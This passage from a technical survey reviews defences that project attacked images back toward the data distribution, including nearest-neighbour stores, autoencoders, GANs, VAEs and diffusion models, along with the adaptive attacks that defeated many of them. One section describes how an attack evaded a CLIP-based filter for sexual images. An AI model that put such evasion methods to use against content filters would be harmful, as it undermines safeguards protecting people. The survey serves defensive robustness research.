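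Finding the right correction is still difficult. Suppose a record has 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average of 500 bytes per packet, and an attacker changes the average to 620. The record now breaks the rule that the average equals total bytes divided by packets, but changing either the average back to 500 or the total to 6,200 would satisfy it. Both corrections change one value, so a preprocessor that minimises the number of changed values would rate them equally, although only the first restores the original. Here the system could instead reject the record, since a genuine one never breaks the rule, or recalculate the average from the traffic.

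Most attackers, however, cannot edit the record directly. They send real traffic, which obeys the arithmetic automatically, and they can change the record by adding packets or making them longer. Similarly, a malicious program has to follow the file format and still run, but its author can add data that it never reads or functions that it never calls. The resulting file is valid, so clamping to the format's rules would leave it unchanged, even if it looks nothing like an ordinary program.

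## Can a store of real examples stand in for the data distribution?

Clamping to a large store of real photographs helps against attacks that ignore the defence, but it does little against attackers who target the search for similar photographs. The store is a finite set of examples used in place of the unknown support of the data distribution. The preprocessor replaces each input with the closest example in the store, or with a blend of the closest few.

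### One neighbour or a blend

In the earlier example with four stored points on the circle, returning the nearest one moved the clean input (0.8, 0.6) a distance of 0.63. If the preprocessor may also return any point on the line between the two nearest examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), it returns (0.6, 0.4), which is only 0.28 away. Blending examples this way moves inputs less, but it risks returning out-of-distribution points such as this one, which is well inside the circle.

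The 2ε guarantee also changes, because a new input x is rarely in the store. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest stored example of its own class, and R the distance to the nearest example of any other class. An attack of size ε can increase the first distance to at most r + ε and reduce the second to no less than R − ε. The nearest example therefore keeps the right class if

ε < (R − r) / 2.

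If x is in the store, r is 0 and the condition reduces to the earlier one, that other classes must be more than 2ε away. If r is larger than R, the defence misclassifies x even without an attack.

One advantage of returning single examples, compared with the ideal preprocessor, is that the base classifier receives only stored examples, so developers can compute and check its answers in advance. An attacker can't exploit an unusual natural image that the classifier gets wrong, and has to make the nearest-example search return the wrong example instead.

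### Fifty billion photographs

In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (2019), Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their largest store held 50 billion images from a social media website. A smaller one held a billion images, each tagged with at least one of 1,500 hashtags that matched ImageNet classes.

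The defence measures distance between image features rather than pixels. To get the features, it runs each image through a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and compresses the output of a late layer to 256 numbers. For each input, it finds the 50 stored images with the closest features and averages the class probabilities that the ResNet-50 gave them in advance.

Some retrieved images belong to none of the 1,000 classes, and the classifier is usually unsure about them. The best weighting scheme therefore favours confident predictions. If s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are a neighbour's class probabilities from highest to lowest, its weight is

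w = (s₁ − s₂)³ + (s₁ − s₃)³ + … + (s₁ − s₂₁)³.

A neighbour with a top probability of 0.9 gets about 27 times the weight of one with 0.3, if the remaining probability is spread thinly in both cases. With the billion-image store, this weighting raised accuracy under one attack from 41.5% to 46.2%.

The attacks used ten steps of PGD, with an ℓ2 change of 6% of the picture's ℓ2 norm. For a picture with colour values around 0.5, that is about as large as changing every value by 8/255. Dubey and colleagues computed the attacks on either the ResNet-50 itself or a smaller network, ResNet-18.

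| Store | Clean accuracy | Attack computed on the ResNet-50 | Attack computed on the ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 1.3 million ImageNet training images | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| 100 million Flickr images | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| 1 billion images with matching hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion images chosen at random | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

Neither attack took the defence into account, so this was a weak test. Methods that need fewer resources did about as well on it. For example, averaging the classifier's predictions over several crops of the picture needs no store and gave 45.6% accuracy against the attack computed on the ResNet-50.

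The 50-billion-image store did worse than the billion-image one, partly because Dubey and colleagues had to compress its features more heavily. Among stores of equal size, those made up of images with matching hashtags beat stores of random images by 1 to 4 percentage points.

### Blending features with a trained shortcut

Zhao and Cho (2018), in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, had already tried blends. Their system retrieves the K stored examples x₁, …, x_K closest to the input, with K set to 5 or 10. If φ(x) stands for the features of x, the permitted outputs are

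α₁φ(x₁) + α₂φ(x₂) + … + α_Kφ(x_K),

where no weight α is negative and the weights add up to 1. These points form the convex hull of the retrieved features, the smallest convex set that contains them. Zhao and Cho blended features because a blend of two pictures' features often corresponds to a plausible picture, which is rarely true of a blend of their pixels.

Exact projection would choose the weights that bring the blend closest to φ(x). Zhao and Cho considered this too expensive with hundreds of features, although the problem has only five or ten unknowns. They trained a shortcut instead. It gives each retrieved example a score,

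βₖ = φ(xₖ)ᵀ U φ(x),

where U is a table of numbers learned in training. It then sets αₖ to exp(βₖ) divided by the sum of exp(βⱼ) over all the retrieved examples.

This is not a projection, because training chooses U to make the final classification accurate, not to keep the output close to the input. The weights are also never exactly zero, so even an input already in the store comes back mixed with its neighbours.

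Blending also gives up the advantage of a finite set of outputs, since the final classifier receives feature combinations that were not in its training data. To reduce errors on these combinations, Zhao and Cho also trained the classifier on random blends of retrieved examples, with the labels blended in the same proportions.

The defence lowered clean accuracy on all three datasets tested. With ten neighbours and this extra training, it fell from 85.15% to 80.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.48% to 92.49% on SVHN. On ImageNet, the share of images with the right class among the top five guesses fell from 88.98% to 77.68%.

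Zhao and Cho also attacked the network that supplies the search features. On CIFAR-10, a one-step attack that typically changed each value by about 5/255 left 33.5% accuracy, compared with 4.2% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, a multi-step attack with a typical change of only 1.6/255 reduced top-five accuracy to 17.7%, compared with 1.8% with no defence.

None of the attacks used gradients through the whole system, including the search. Zhao and Cho believed the system was more robust because the search had no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA that same year to attack defences without usable gradients, so the system's true robustness is probably lower than reported. When Dubey and colleagues later tested the method on ImageNet with a ResNet-18, its first guess was correct for 25.9% of attacked images.

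### Why the search is a target

In pixel space, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can change the ℓ2 distance to any stored image by at most ε. This limit does not apply to distances in feature space, so the gap between R and r may look large there and still be easy to cross. Developers use features anyway because searching by pixel distance is inaccurate for most photographs.

Dubey and colleagues saw part of this trade-off when they compared layers of the ResNet-50. Features from early layers changed less under attack but also responded to differences unrelated to a picture's subject. Late layers gave higher accuracy, but their advantage shrank as the attack got stronger.

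They also designed two attacks on their own defence. One adds the classifier's gradients at the picture's 50 nearest neighbours to the usual gradient. The other pushes the picture's features away from those of its neighbours, so that the search finds different images. When the attacker had the same billion images as the defender, the defence gave little protection.

The defence was robust again when the attacker had a different store. When attacker and defender each had 500 million images, accuracy fell quickly as the overlap between their stores grew, but the defence remained effective when the overlap was small. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that this is security through secrecy, which fails against a true white-box attacker. They argue that it may be practical because few attackers could obtain the same hundreds of millions of images.

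A later experiment casts doubt on that argument. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) built a filter for sexual images with a store of 1,500 pictures: 500 safe, 500 unsafe and 500 borderline. The filter gives each new picture the label of the stored picture with the most similar CLIP features. The attacker knew the feature network but had never seen the store. The attack moved an unsafe picture's features toward those of 16 safe pictures that were not in the store.

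With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack cut the share of unsafe pictures the filter caught from 91.6% to 4.2%. The attacker did not need the defender's images, because other pictures of the same class have similar features. The hidden store may have looked safer in the earlier tests because those attacks took only 10 steps, against 200 here, and pushed features away from the neighbours without aiming at another class. The tasks also differ, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the filter has three.

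The result also weakens another argument made by Dubey and colleagues. They observed that many of their defence's errors were between similar classes, such as a golden retriever labelled as a Labrador, and that such errors would not help someone trying to pass off an objectionable picture as harmless. The attack on the filter, however, did pass off objectionable pictures as harmless.

Croce and colleagues then switched to features from an adversarially trained version of CLIP. With these features, the filter caught 92.2% of unsafe pictures without an attack and 75.0% under attack. The store stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from the features. An attacker who also knew the store might do better.

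### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Other defences use stored examples to classify inputs directly. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training examples closest to the input and chooses a label by majority vote. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed in 2018, repeats this search in every layer of a neural network and adds up the votes. It also computes a credibility score, which is low when the neighbours disagree more than they do for ordinary inputs.

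These votes are hard to attack with gradients because they change only when one example replaces another among the nearest k. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) replaced the votes with a smooth approximation, in which an example's vote fades as its distance passes a threshold. Their attack then moves the input toward a chosen group of examples from another class, in all layers at once.

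On MNIST, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors had a clean accuracy of 98.83%. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, Papernot and McDaniel's own adaptive attack left it at 88.91%, but the new attack reduced it to 17.44%. At a budget of 0.3 it fell to zero. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier that compared pixels kept 85.14% at the 0.2 budget, although its clean accuracy was lower, at 95.74%.

Rejecting every input with a credibility score below 0.1 reduced clean accuracy to 91.15% and still let through 28% of the successful attacks at the 0.2 budget.

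Sitawarin and Wagner then proposed a defence of their own. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) searches only one layer, and its first results seemed to beat the best existing defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A year later, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved the attack. The new version updates its choice of examples and its threshold as the input moves, and it also tries starting from nearby images of other classes. The table gives the average ℓ2 change each attack needed to fool four MNIST classifiers:

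| Where the search takes place | Clean accuracy | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 96.71% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Every layer (Deep k-Nearest Neighbors) | 98.77% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| One layer (their own defence) | 99.10% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Several layers, compressed (the web-scale method) | 98.38% | 2.01 | 1.26 |

A standard attack needed an average change of 1.40 to fool the same network without search, and 2.83 after adversarial training. The web-scale method therefore looked more robust than the plain network under the old attack and slightly less robust under the new one. Sitawarin and Wagner caution that they tested their own MNIST version, which weighted all neighbours equally, and that the method might do better on ImageNet. Searching the features of an adversarially trained network raised the average change needed to fool the web-scale method to 2.40, still below the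 2.83 for that network alone.

A store can guarantee that small pixel changes won't alter the answer if the network limits how far its features can move for a given change in the pixels. The (R − r)/2 rule then gives a safe distance in pixel space. The 2019 defence paper built a version of this with a single nearest neighbour. For 80% of MNIST test images, it guaranteed that no ℓ2 change of 0.5 or less could alter the answer, but for changes of up to 1 the guarantee covered only 36%.

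### Sparse and crowded stores

Clamping to a sparse store moves clean inputs a long way, which is probably why clean accuracy fell 29 points when Dubey and colleagues used only ImageNet's training images, compared with 8 points for the billion-image store. Accuracy rose by about the same number of points each time they doubled the store, so each further gain of that size needs as many new images as the store already holds.

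A large store can still be far too sparse when the data has many dimensions. Suppose a store holds 10,000 random points from each of Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres in 500 dimensions. For a new point on the outer sphere, the nearest stored point on the same sphere is typically about 1.67 away, but the nearest on the inner sphere is only about 1.50 away. The preprocessor would therefore send almost every outer point to the wrong class, even without an attacker. Fixing this with more random examples would take over 10¹⁶⁰ of them. The problem is much milder for photographs, which vary in far fewer directions than points on these spheres do.

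Adding examples reduces r, but it also reduces R. If every label is right, R cannot fall below the true gap between the classes, and the store approaches the ideal preprocessor as it grows. The web-scale defence cannot guarantee correct labels, because it labels each stored image with the prediction of a ResNet-50, which misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet's test images. A denser store therefore puts more mislabelled and irrelevant pictures within the attacker's reach.

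Averaging over many neighbours reduces the effect of any one bad example. In Dubey and colleagues' tests, accuracy under attack rose with the number of neighbours and levelled off at about 50. But each additional neighbour is further from the input, so the store must be dense to keep them all close.

### Retrieval defences since 2025

Few recent defences clamp input images to a store of clean ones. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview, sorts defences for models such as CLIP into those that change the model during training, those that change it during use and those that leave it unchanged. It does not treat retrieval of clean images as a separate category.

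Some newer defences use a store of examples to detect attacks. *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) uses a growing database of known attacks. The system retrieves the stored patches and images most similar to the input and gives them to a vision-language model, which decides whether the input contains an adversarial patch. The best model reached 98% accuracy. Because the database represents known attacks rather than natural images, a new kind of patch may have no close match in it.

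Khan and Krawczyk (2025) studied a method closer to clamping in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*. The detectors look for defects in photographs of manufactured goods by storing features from small regions of a few normal photographs, then flagging regions whose features are far from everything in the store. Distance from the store serves as the constraint function c. With four normal photographs, a PGD attack at 8/255 reduced AUROC from 97.5% to 25.8%, so the detector usually ranked defective items as more normal than sound ones.

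Their defence adds a small network that moves altered features back toward clean ones before the search. It also repeats the search on eight slightly shifted copies of the picture and takes the median. The defence raised AUROC under the original attack to 76.2%, but an adaptive attack that combined BPDA and EOT lowered it to 67.1%. AUROC under the original attack also depended on the number of stored photographs, rising from 65.1% with one to 82.6% with eight.

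## Can density models and other generative models stand in for the data distribution?

A generative model can bring an attacked input closer to the data, but adaptive attacks have defeated most of the defences built on one. The model is trained on examples and can then produce new inputs or estimate how probable a given input is. Unlike a stored set of photographs, it also covers the gaps between its examples, but only with estimates, and an attacker can search for places where those estimates are wrong.

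### Reconstructing the input with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, usually after squeezing it through a smaller representation. MagNet, the 2017 defence by Meng and Chen, trains autoencoders on normal images only and uses them in two steps:

1. It compares the input z with its reconstruction AE(z) and rejects the input if the difference exceeds a threshold. For CIFAR-10 it also compares the classifier's outputs for z and AE(z).
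2. If the input passes, the classifier receives AE(z) instead of z.

The second step is only loosely a projection, because the autoencoder is trained only on normal images and only to reproduce them. It isn't trained to map an abnormal image to the closest normal one.

Meng and Chen claimed robustness only against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the autoencoders' weights. To keep those weights secret, MagNet trains several autoencoders and picks one at random. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, got around this by training 32 autoencoders of their own and searching for the smallest change that fooled the classifier whichever of the 32 processed the image first, and that passed all 32 detection tests. They set their detectors to reject 1% of normal images, ten times the defender's rate, so that an image that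 passed would probably pass the real detectors too.

They also attacked APE-GAN, which trains a network to turn attacked images back into clean ones. It learns from attacked examples and from a second network that tries to tell its outputs from real images. For each test image, they chose a wrong class at random and measured the average ℓ2 change needed to produce it:

| Defence | Images | Change needed without the defence | Change needed with it | Attack success with the defence |
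|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 99% |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 100% |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 | 100% |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 100% |

The defences forced attackers to make somewhat larger changes but hardly ever stopped the attacks. APE-GAN's repairs moved the attacked images further from the originals, raising the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8, and made faint lines from the attack more pronounced.

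### Two ways to relax the ideal preprocessor

The ideal preprocessor's output is in-distribution and, subject to that, as close as possible to the input. Two defences from 2018 each keep one of these requirements and relax the other.

PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, fixes the distance and maximises the density:

maximise p(u) over u,  subject to every value of u being within ε_d of the same value in z.

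The density p comes from PixelCNN, a network that goes through an image one colour value at a time and predicts the probability of each value from those before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole image. PixelDefend goes through the values in the same order. At each one, it uses PixelCNN to compute the probability of each of the 256 possible settings, given the values it has already cleaned, and picks the most likely setting within ε_d of the input value.

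This greedy method can miss the most probable image. Suppose the first value could be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. If the most probable continuation after A has probability 0.5 and the most probable after B has probability 1, then the best image starting with A has probability 0.30 and the best starting with B has probability 0.40. PixelDefend still chooses A, because A is the more probable first value.

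Defense-GAN, by Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, fixes the set of possible outputs and minimises the distance:

minimise ‖G(w) − z‖₂ over codes w.

G is the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). It learns to turn random codes into images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Defense-GAN starts from several random codes, uses gradient descent to adjust each so that its image moves closer to the input, and gives the classifier the closest image. Jalal and colleagues call this general approach "invert and classify" because the search runs the generator backwards, from an image to a code.

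PixelDefend can't move an input further than ε_d, so its output may still be out-of-distribution. For the circle of radius 1, with ε_d = 0.1, it can move (1.2, 0.5) no closer than (1.1, 0.4), which is still 0.17 outside. It also alters normal inputs whenever a more probable one is within reach. Defense-GAN always returns something the generator can produce, but if the generator can't produce a particular kind of image, the closest output may be far from a normal input of that kind.

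### Attacks on PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend has no useful gradient, because it makes thousands of choices in sequence, each depending on the earlier ones. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked it with BPDA, replacing PixelDefend with the identity function when computing gradients. At the usual ℓ∞ budget, the attack reduced the accuracy of a PixelDefend-protected CIFAR-10 network to 9%, compared with a clean accuracy of 95%. Song and colleagues had reported up to 70% accuracy under their strongest attack, in tests that also covered adversarially trained networks. Athalye and colleagues found that PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained network.

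One attack on Defense-GAN, called reparameterisation, optimises a code w instead of pixels and submits the generated image G(w). If Defense-GAN's search for the nearest generated image were exact, it would return G(w) unchanged, so the attacker could ignore the search and use only the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to w. The attack would then have reduced accuracy on MNIST to 0%.

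The real Defense-GAN did better than this because its search often failed to recover the attacker's image and returned a different one, which the classifier labelled correctly. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA instead, which reduced accuracy to 55%, compared with the more than 90% that Defense-GAN's designers had reported under standard attacks. The attack by Jalal and colleagues described earlier then reduced accuracy to 3%. Much of the apparent robustness had come from the unreliable search, which an attacker could also plan around.

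### Choosing among likely neighbours

*Manifold Projection for Adversarial Defense on Face Recognition* (Zhou, Liang and Chen, 2020) replaces the gradient search with random sampling. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which turns each input into a range of possible codes instead of a single one. The defence shrinks a face from 128 by 128 pixels to 32 by 32, draws 1,000 codes for it, clips unusual code values, and turns each code into a full-size face. It then gives the recognition system the face closest to the input, pixel by pixel.

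The VAE was trained with a second network that assessed only whether the generated faces looked real. The usual training, which matches the output to the input pixel by pixel, teaches a VAE to preserve everything in the input, including an attacker's perturbation. Shrinking the input removes part of the perturbation too, but also removes information about the face. With inputs of 128 by 128 pixels, the VAE kept more of the perturbation, and with 16 by 16 it produced an arbitrary face unrelated to the input.

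The system had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, for 3,000 matching and 3,000 non-matching pairs. Without the defence, a PGD attack at 8/255 reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 0.3%. With the defence, accuracy was 82.8% under a PGD attack that ignored it, but fell to 57.3% when Zhou and colleagues used BPDA to attack the whole system. That is not much protection, since a system that always answered "same person" would get 50% under any attack. A stronger attack might lower accuracy further, because the defence draws its codes at random and Zhou and colleagues mention EOT only for a competing method.

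They also changed the codes directly, so that the attacked faces stayed on the VAE's manifold, and accuracy was then 66.7%. Some of these faces looked noticeably different from the original person, and the defence could not handle them. That failure is hard to blame on the preprocessor, because a plausible face of a different person is already its own nearest plausible face.

### Density models can prefer foreign images

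PixelDefend assumes that more probable images are more natural. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues showed that trained density models often break this assumption. They trained Glow, a density model that converts images into random noise through reversible steps, on CIFAR-10, then measured the density it assigned to photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They reported density in bits per colour value, where a lower number means a higher density.

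| Training data | Rating of new images of the same kind | Rating of foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST) |

The model was trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, but it assigned much higher density to SVHN's house numbers, which were not in its training data. The difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 values, so the density of an average SVHN image was about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of an average CIFAR-10 image. PixelCNN and VAEs showed the same pattern.

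Nalisnick and colleagues attributed much of this to contrast. SVHN images have roughly the same average colour as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around it, so they fall near the centre of the distribution the model learned. Reducing an image's contrast also raised its density. Better training alone may not fix this, because even a perfect model can assign high density to atypical images, such as the grey picture among noisy ones described earlier.

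A test c that accepts everything above a density threshold would therefore let these foreign images through unchanged. PixelDefend is less exposed because it can change each pixel value only slightly, but it still tends to make images smoother and flatter within that limit. This smoothing can erase an attacker's fine pattern without restoring what the pattern replaced.

Some defences don't estimate density. In *DDAD*, Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) compare a batch of incoming images with clean ones, using a measure of how much two sets of samples differ. Batches that look clean go straight to the classifier, while a trained denoiser repairs the others. Zhang and colleagues argue that measuring the difference between distributions is easier than estimating a density. They also prove that the error rate on attacked data is at most the error rate on clean data plus a distance between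 the two distributions. An attacker who shrinks this distance to escape detection therefore also limits how much error the attack can cause.

That distance can be as large as 2, but an error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if the two distributions are already fairly similar. The bound also applies to whole distributions, not single inputs. If an attacker sends only the rare natural photographs that the classifier gets wrong, the collection is very unusual even though every photograph in it is in-distribution.

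### Bridges between the classes

Generators have a different problem, because most of them start from codes drawn from a single Gaussian distribution, which covers one connected region. A generator is continuous, so changing the code gradually changes the image gradually. If one code gives a cat and another gives a truck, the codes between them must give something between a cat and a truck, even if the data contains no such image.

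Jang and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Suppose the data fall on several separate surfaces, at least one per class, with a little noise around them. They first proved that if the classes are far enough apart compared with the noise, some density threshold keeps all the surfaces without joining two classes into one region. Now suppose the generator's codes come from fewer bell-shaped clouds than there are surfaces. The region where the generator's density exceeds the threshold then has a different number of separate pieces from the matching region for the real data, so the generator produces some points where its own density is above the threshold but the real data's density is below it. Invert and classify can return these points.

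They tested this on three sets of points in a plane: two interlocking half-moons, three spirals, and two circles, one inside the other. For each set, they trained one model in the usual way, with one cloud fewer than the number of classes, and a second, class-aware model with one cloud per class. Training matched each of the second model's clouds to the points of its own class. Plots of the usual models showed bridges between the classes, while the class-aware models mostly kept the classes apart.

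Then they moved points 0.2 straight off the true curves and used each model to bring them back. The table gives the average distance between the restored point and the original:

| Dataset | Usual model | Class-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

Bridges alone probably don't explain the usual models' errors. If a model can generate the original point, an exact projection returns a point at most 0.4 from it, by the 2ε argument. The averages are well above that, so many searches must have stopped in the wrong place. Jang and colleagues show one search that began on the wrong half-moon and stayed there. The class-aware method starts a search on each curve, so part of its advantage comes from better starting points. But in a further test that gave both methods the same number of starts, the class-aware model still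 produced decision boundaries closer to those of an exact projection.

The remedy requires knowing how many separate pieces the data have. The number of classes is a first estimate, but photographs of one class might form several pieces, and nobody knows how many. The remedy also makes false points improbable but not impossible. The models in this experiment are reversible and can generate any point in the plane from a sufficiently unusual code, so a search that ignored how unusual the code was would return the attacked input.

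Bridges may do limited harm when attacks are small and classes are well separated, since the clamped input can travel only a short way along a bridge. But nobody has trained or tested the base classifier on the inputs in even that short stretch.

### One density model for each class

Schott and colleagues drop the base classifier, which they regard as the weak point of these defences. Their model for MNIST, called Analysis by Synthesis, trains a separate VAE on each of the ten digits. To classify an image x, it asks how well each VAE can reproduce it. Leaving out a constant, the score for digit c is

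ℓ_c(x) = max over w of [ −‖G_c(w) − x‖² / 2σ² − penalty(w) ],

where G_c(w) is the image that the VAE for digit c draws from code w, σ sets how much a mismatch counts, and the penalty grows as the code becomes more unusual. The model picks the digit with the highest score. If every score is low, as it is for an image that resembles no digit, the model gives all ten digits similar probabilities instead of making a confident guess.

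Each score includes a projection onto one digit's images, so the model resembles the classifier that measures the distance to each class's support. A small change to x can change these distances only slightly, so Schott and colleagues could derive, for each image, a size below which no change can alter the predicted class. This size averaged 0.69 in ℓ2 distance, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the best code for each digit.

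They also attacked the model and several others with a wide range of methods and counted an image as safe only if every attack failed:

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ2 change up to 1.5 | ℓ∞ change up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
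| One VAE per digit | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| One VAE per digit, pixels rounded | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The network adversarially trained on ℓ∞ attacks did poorly when the attacker could change a few pixels completely. The VAEs did much better against those attacks and under the ℓ2 limit. Their good result under the ℓ∞ limit came largely from rounding pixel values, which works on MNIST because nearly every pixel is already black or white. But rounding halved their accuracy under the ℓ2 limit, so neither the version with rounding nor the one without it was best under every limit.

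When attacks on the VAEs succeeded, the altered images often looked to a person like something between two digits, whereas the ordinary network failed on changes that were almost invisible.

These results are upper bounds on the model's robustness, and the search makes better attacks hard to design. Schott and colleagues could not compute gradients through the search, which they acknowledge may give their model an unfair advantage. They instead estimated gradients by making small changes to the image, ran attacks that need only the model's answers, and designed an attack that moves an image toward the best reconstruction from another digit's VAE.

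The method takes a lot of computation. For each digit, the model tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent, so it has to generate more than 80,000 images to classify one. A dataset with 1,000 classes would need a hundred times as many. The method also did badly on photographs, reaching a clean accuracy of only 54% in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that a photograph's density depends mostly on background and texture, which are little help in telling whether it shows a cat or a dog.

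### Better generators and the same search

Invert and classify has returned with stronger generators. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, use a consistency model, a fast relative of a diffusion model that turns random noise into an image in one step. Their defence, CMAP, works as follows:

1. It draws ten random codes.
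2. Over 200 steps of gradient descent, it adjusts the codes so that the images they generate match the input, both in pixel values and in a measure of local structure. A penalty keeps the average and spread of the codes close to those of ordinary random noise.
3. The base classifier labels all ten images, and the most common label wins.

The generator is so flexible that, without the penalty, a long search makes the generated images copy the attacker's pattern too. On CIFAR-10, moving from a weak penalty to the chosen setting raised robust accuracy from 65.1% to 74.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.5% to 88.7%. A penalty four times stronger than the chosen one lowered both, to 71.2% robust and 80.7% clean.

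The results depend heavily on the choice of generator. With a GAN in place of the consistency model, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 45.8%, because the search could not find codes that reproduced the inputs. A VAE gave 92.8% clean accuracy but was less robust than the consistency model, with 58.8% accuracy under the PGD attack. On 100 classes of ImageNet, CMAP with the consistency model reduced one classifier's clean accuracy from 78.6% to 61.9%, and an attack at 4/255 lowered accuracy further to 39.9%.

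Zhang and colleagues measured these robust accuracies using attacks that combined EOT with gradients from part of a diffusion model's denoising process, rather than gradients through the 200-step search. They present the difficulty of attacking the search directly as a strength of CMAP, but designers have mistaken this kind of difficulty for robustness before.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack has stalled for lack of useful gradients. One is that a larger budget does not help the attacker. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, left CMAP with 78.7% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and 80.7% at 16/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make any smaller change. The difference is within the variation between runs, but if doubling the budget doesn't lower accuracy, the attack is probably not working properly.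 Doubling the budget did lower accuracy under the PGD attack, from 74.6% to 64.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack for CMAP. It starts from codes that reproduce the clean image, moves them until the generated image fools the classifier, and trims the result to fit the budget. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack was 68%, lower than under either standard attack at 8/255. The attack does not optimise against what CMAP's search will return for the trimmed image, and one that did could plausibly lower accuracy further.

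### An autoencoder that has to stay secret

In *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, a 2025 conference paper, Li, Yin and colleagues return to the autoencoder but train the classifier to work with it. They first train a small autoencoder on clean images, using only three layers for CIFAR-10. During adversarial training, they attack the autoencoder and classifier together and teach the classifier to label the reconstructed images correctly.

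For one CIFAR-10 network, reported accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.5% with ordinary adversarial training to 82.2%, almost the same as its clean accuracy of 82.3%. But Li and colleagues state that the attacker must not discover the autoencoder. They say it would be much less effective against an attacker who targeted the autoencoder and classifier as one unit. The 82.2% therefore doesn't measure robustness against an attacker who knows the defence.

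They also attacked the network with images computed on a different network. This attack should be weaker because it uses no gradients from the target, yet accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 64.0%, compared with 82.2% under the direct attack. Athalye and colleagues list this reversal as another sign of misleading gradients. Ordinary adversarial training scored 61.9% in the same test, so the autoencoder's benefit shrank from almost 34 points to about two.

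Li and colleagues propose training many autoencoders, choosing one at random and keeping others in reserve in case an attacker identifies it. They assume that an attack built for one autoencoder will rarely work on another. MagNet relied on a similar assumption in 2017, and Carlini and Wagner defeated it by training autoencoders of their own.

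## How do diffusion models pull an input toward the data?

A diffusion model is a generative model trained to remove random noise from data. Defences that use a diffusion model add noise to the input, which drowns out the attacker's pattern, and then remove the noise, which moves the input toward the data. The pull is strong in directions where clean data hardly vary and weak where they vary a lot, so these defences can leave an on-manifold attack almost intact. A related defence has a mathematical guarantee against small changes, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the denoiser moving the input toward the data.

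### Adding noise and learning to remove it

To train a diffusion model, developers mix each clean image x with random noise:

xₜ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε,

where ε contains an independent standard normal number for every colour value. As the time t runs from 0 to 1, α falls from 1, which means no noise, to almost 0, which means almost nothing else. Dividing by √α gives the clean image plus noise of variance σ² = (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.9, for example, the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.33.

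A neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and the time t. Its squared-error loss is lowest when it predicts the average of all the possible answers. Subtracting the predicted noise therefore gives an average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how probable each is.

Dividing the predicted noise by −√(1 − α) gives the score of the noisy data, which is the gradient of their log density and points toward more probable inputs. Adding noise spreads the data over the whole space, so this score exists everywhere, even if the clean data lie on a thin manifold and have no density in the usual sense.

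To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1. It removes a little of the predicted noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats until t = 0. With an exact score and very small steps, this reverse process would produce a random sample from the data distribution.

### The DiffPure procedure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, start the reverse process from a noisy version of the input instead of from pure noise. Their defence, DiffPure, works as follows:

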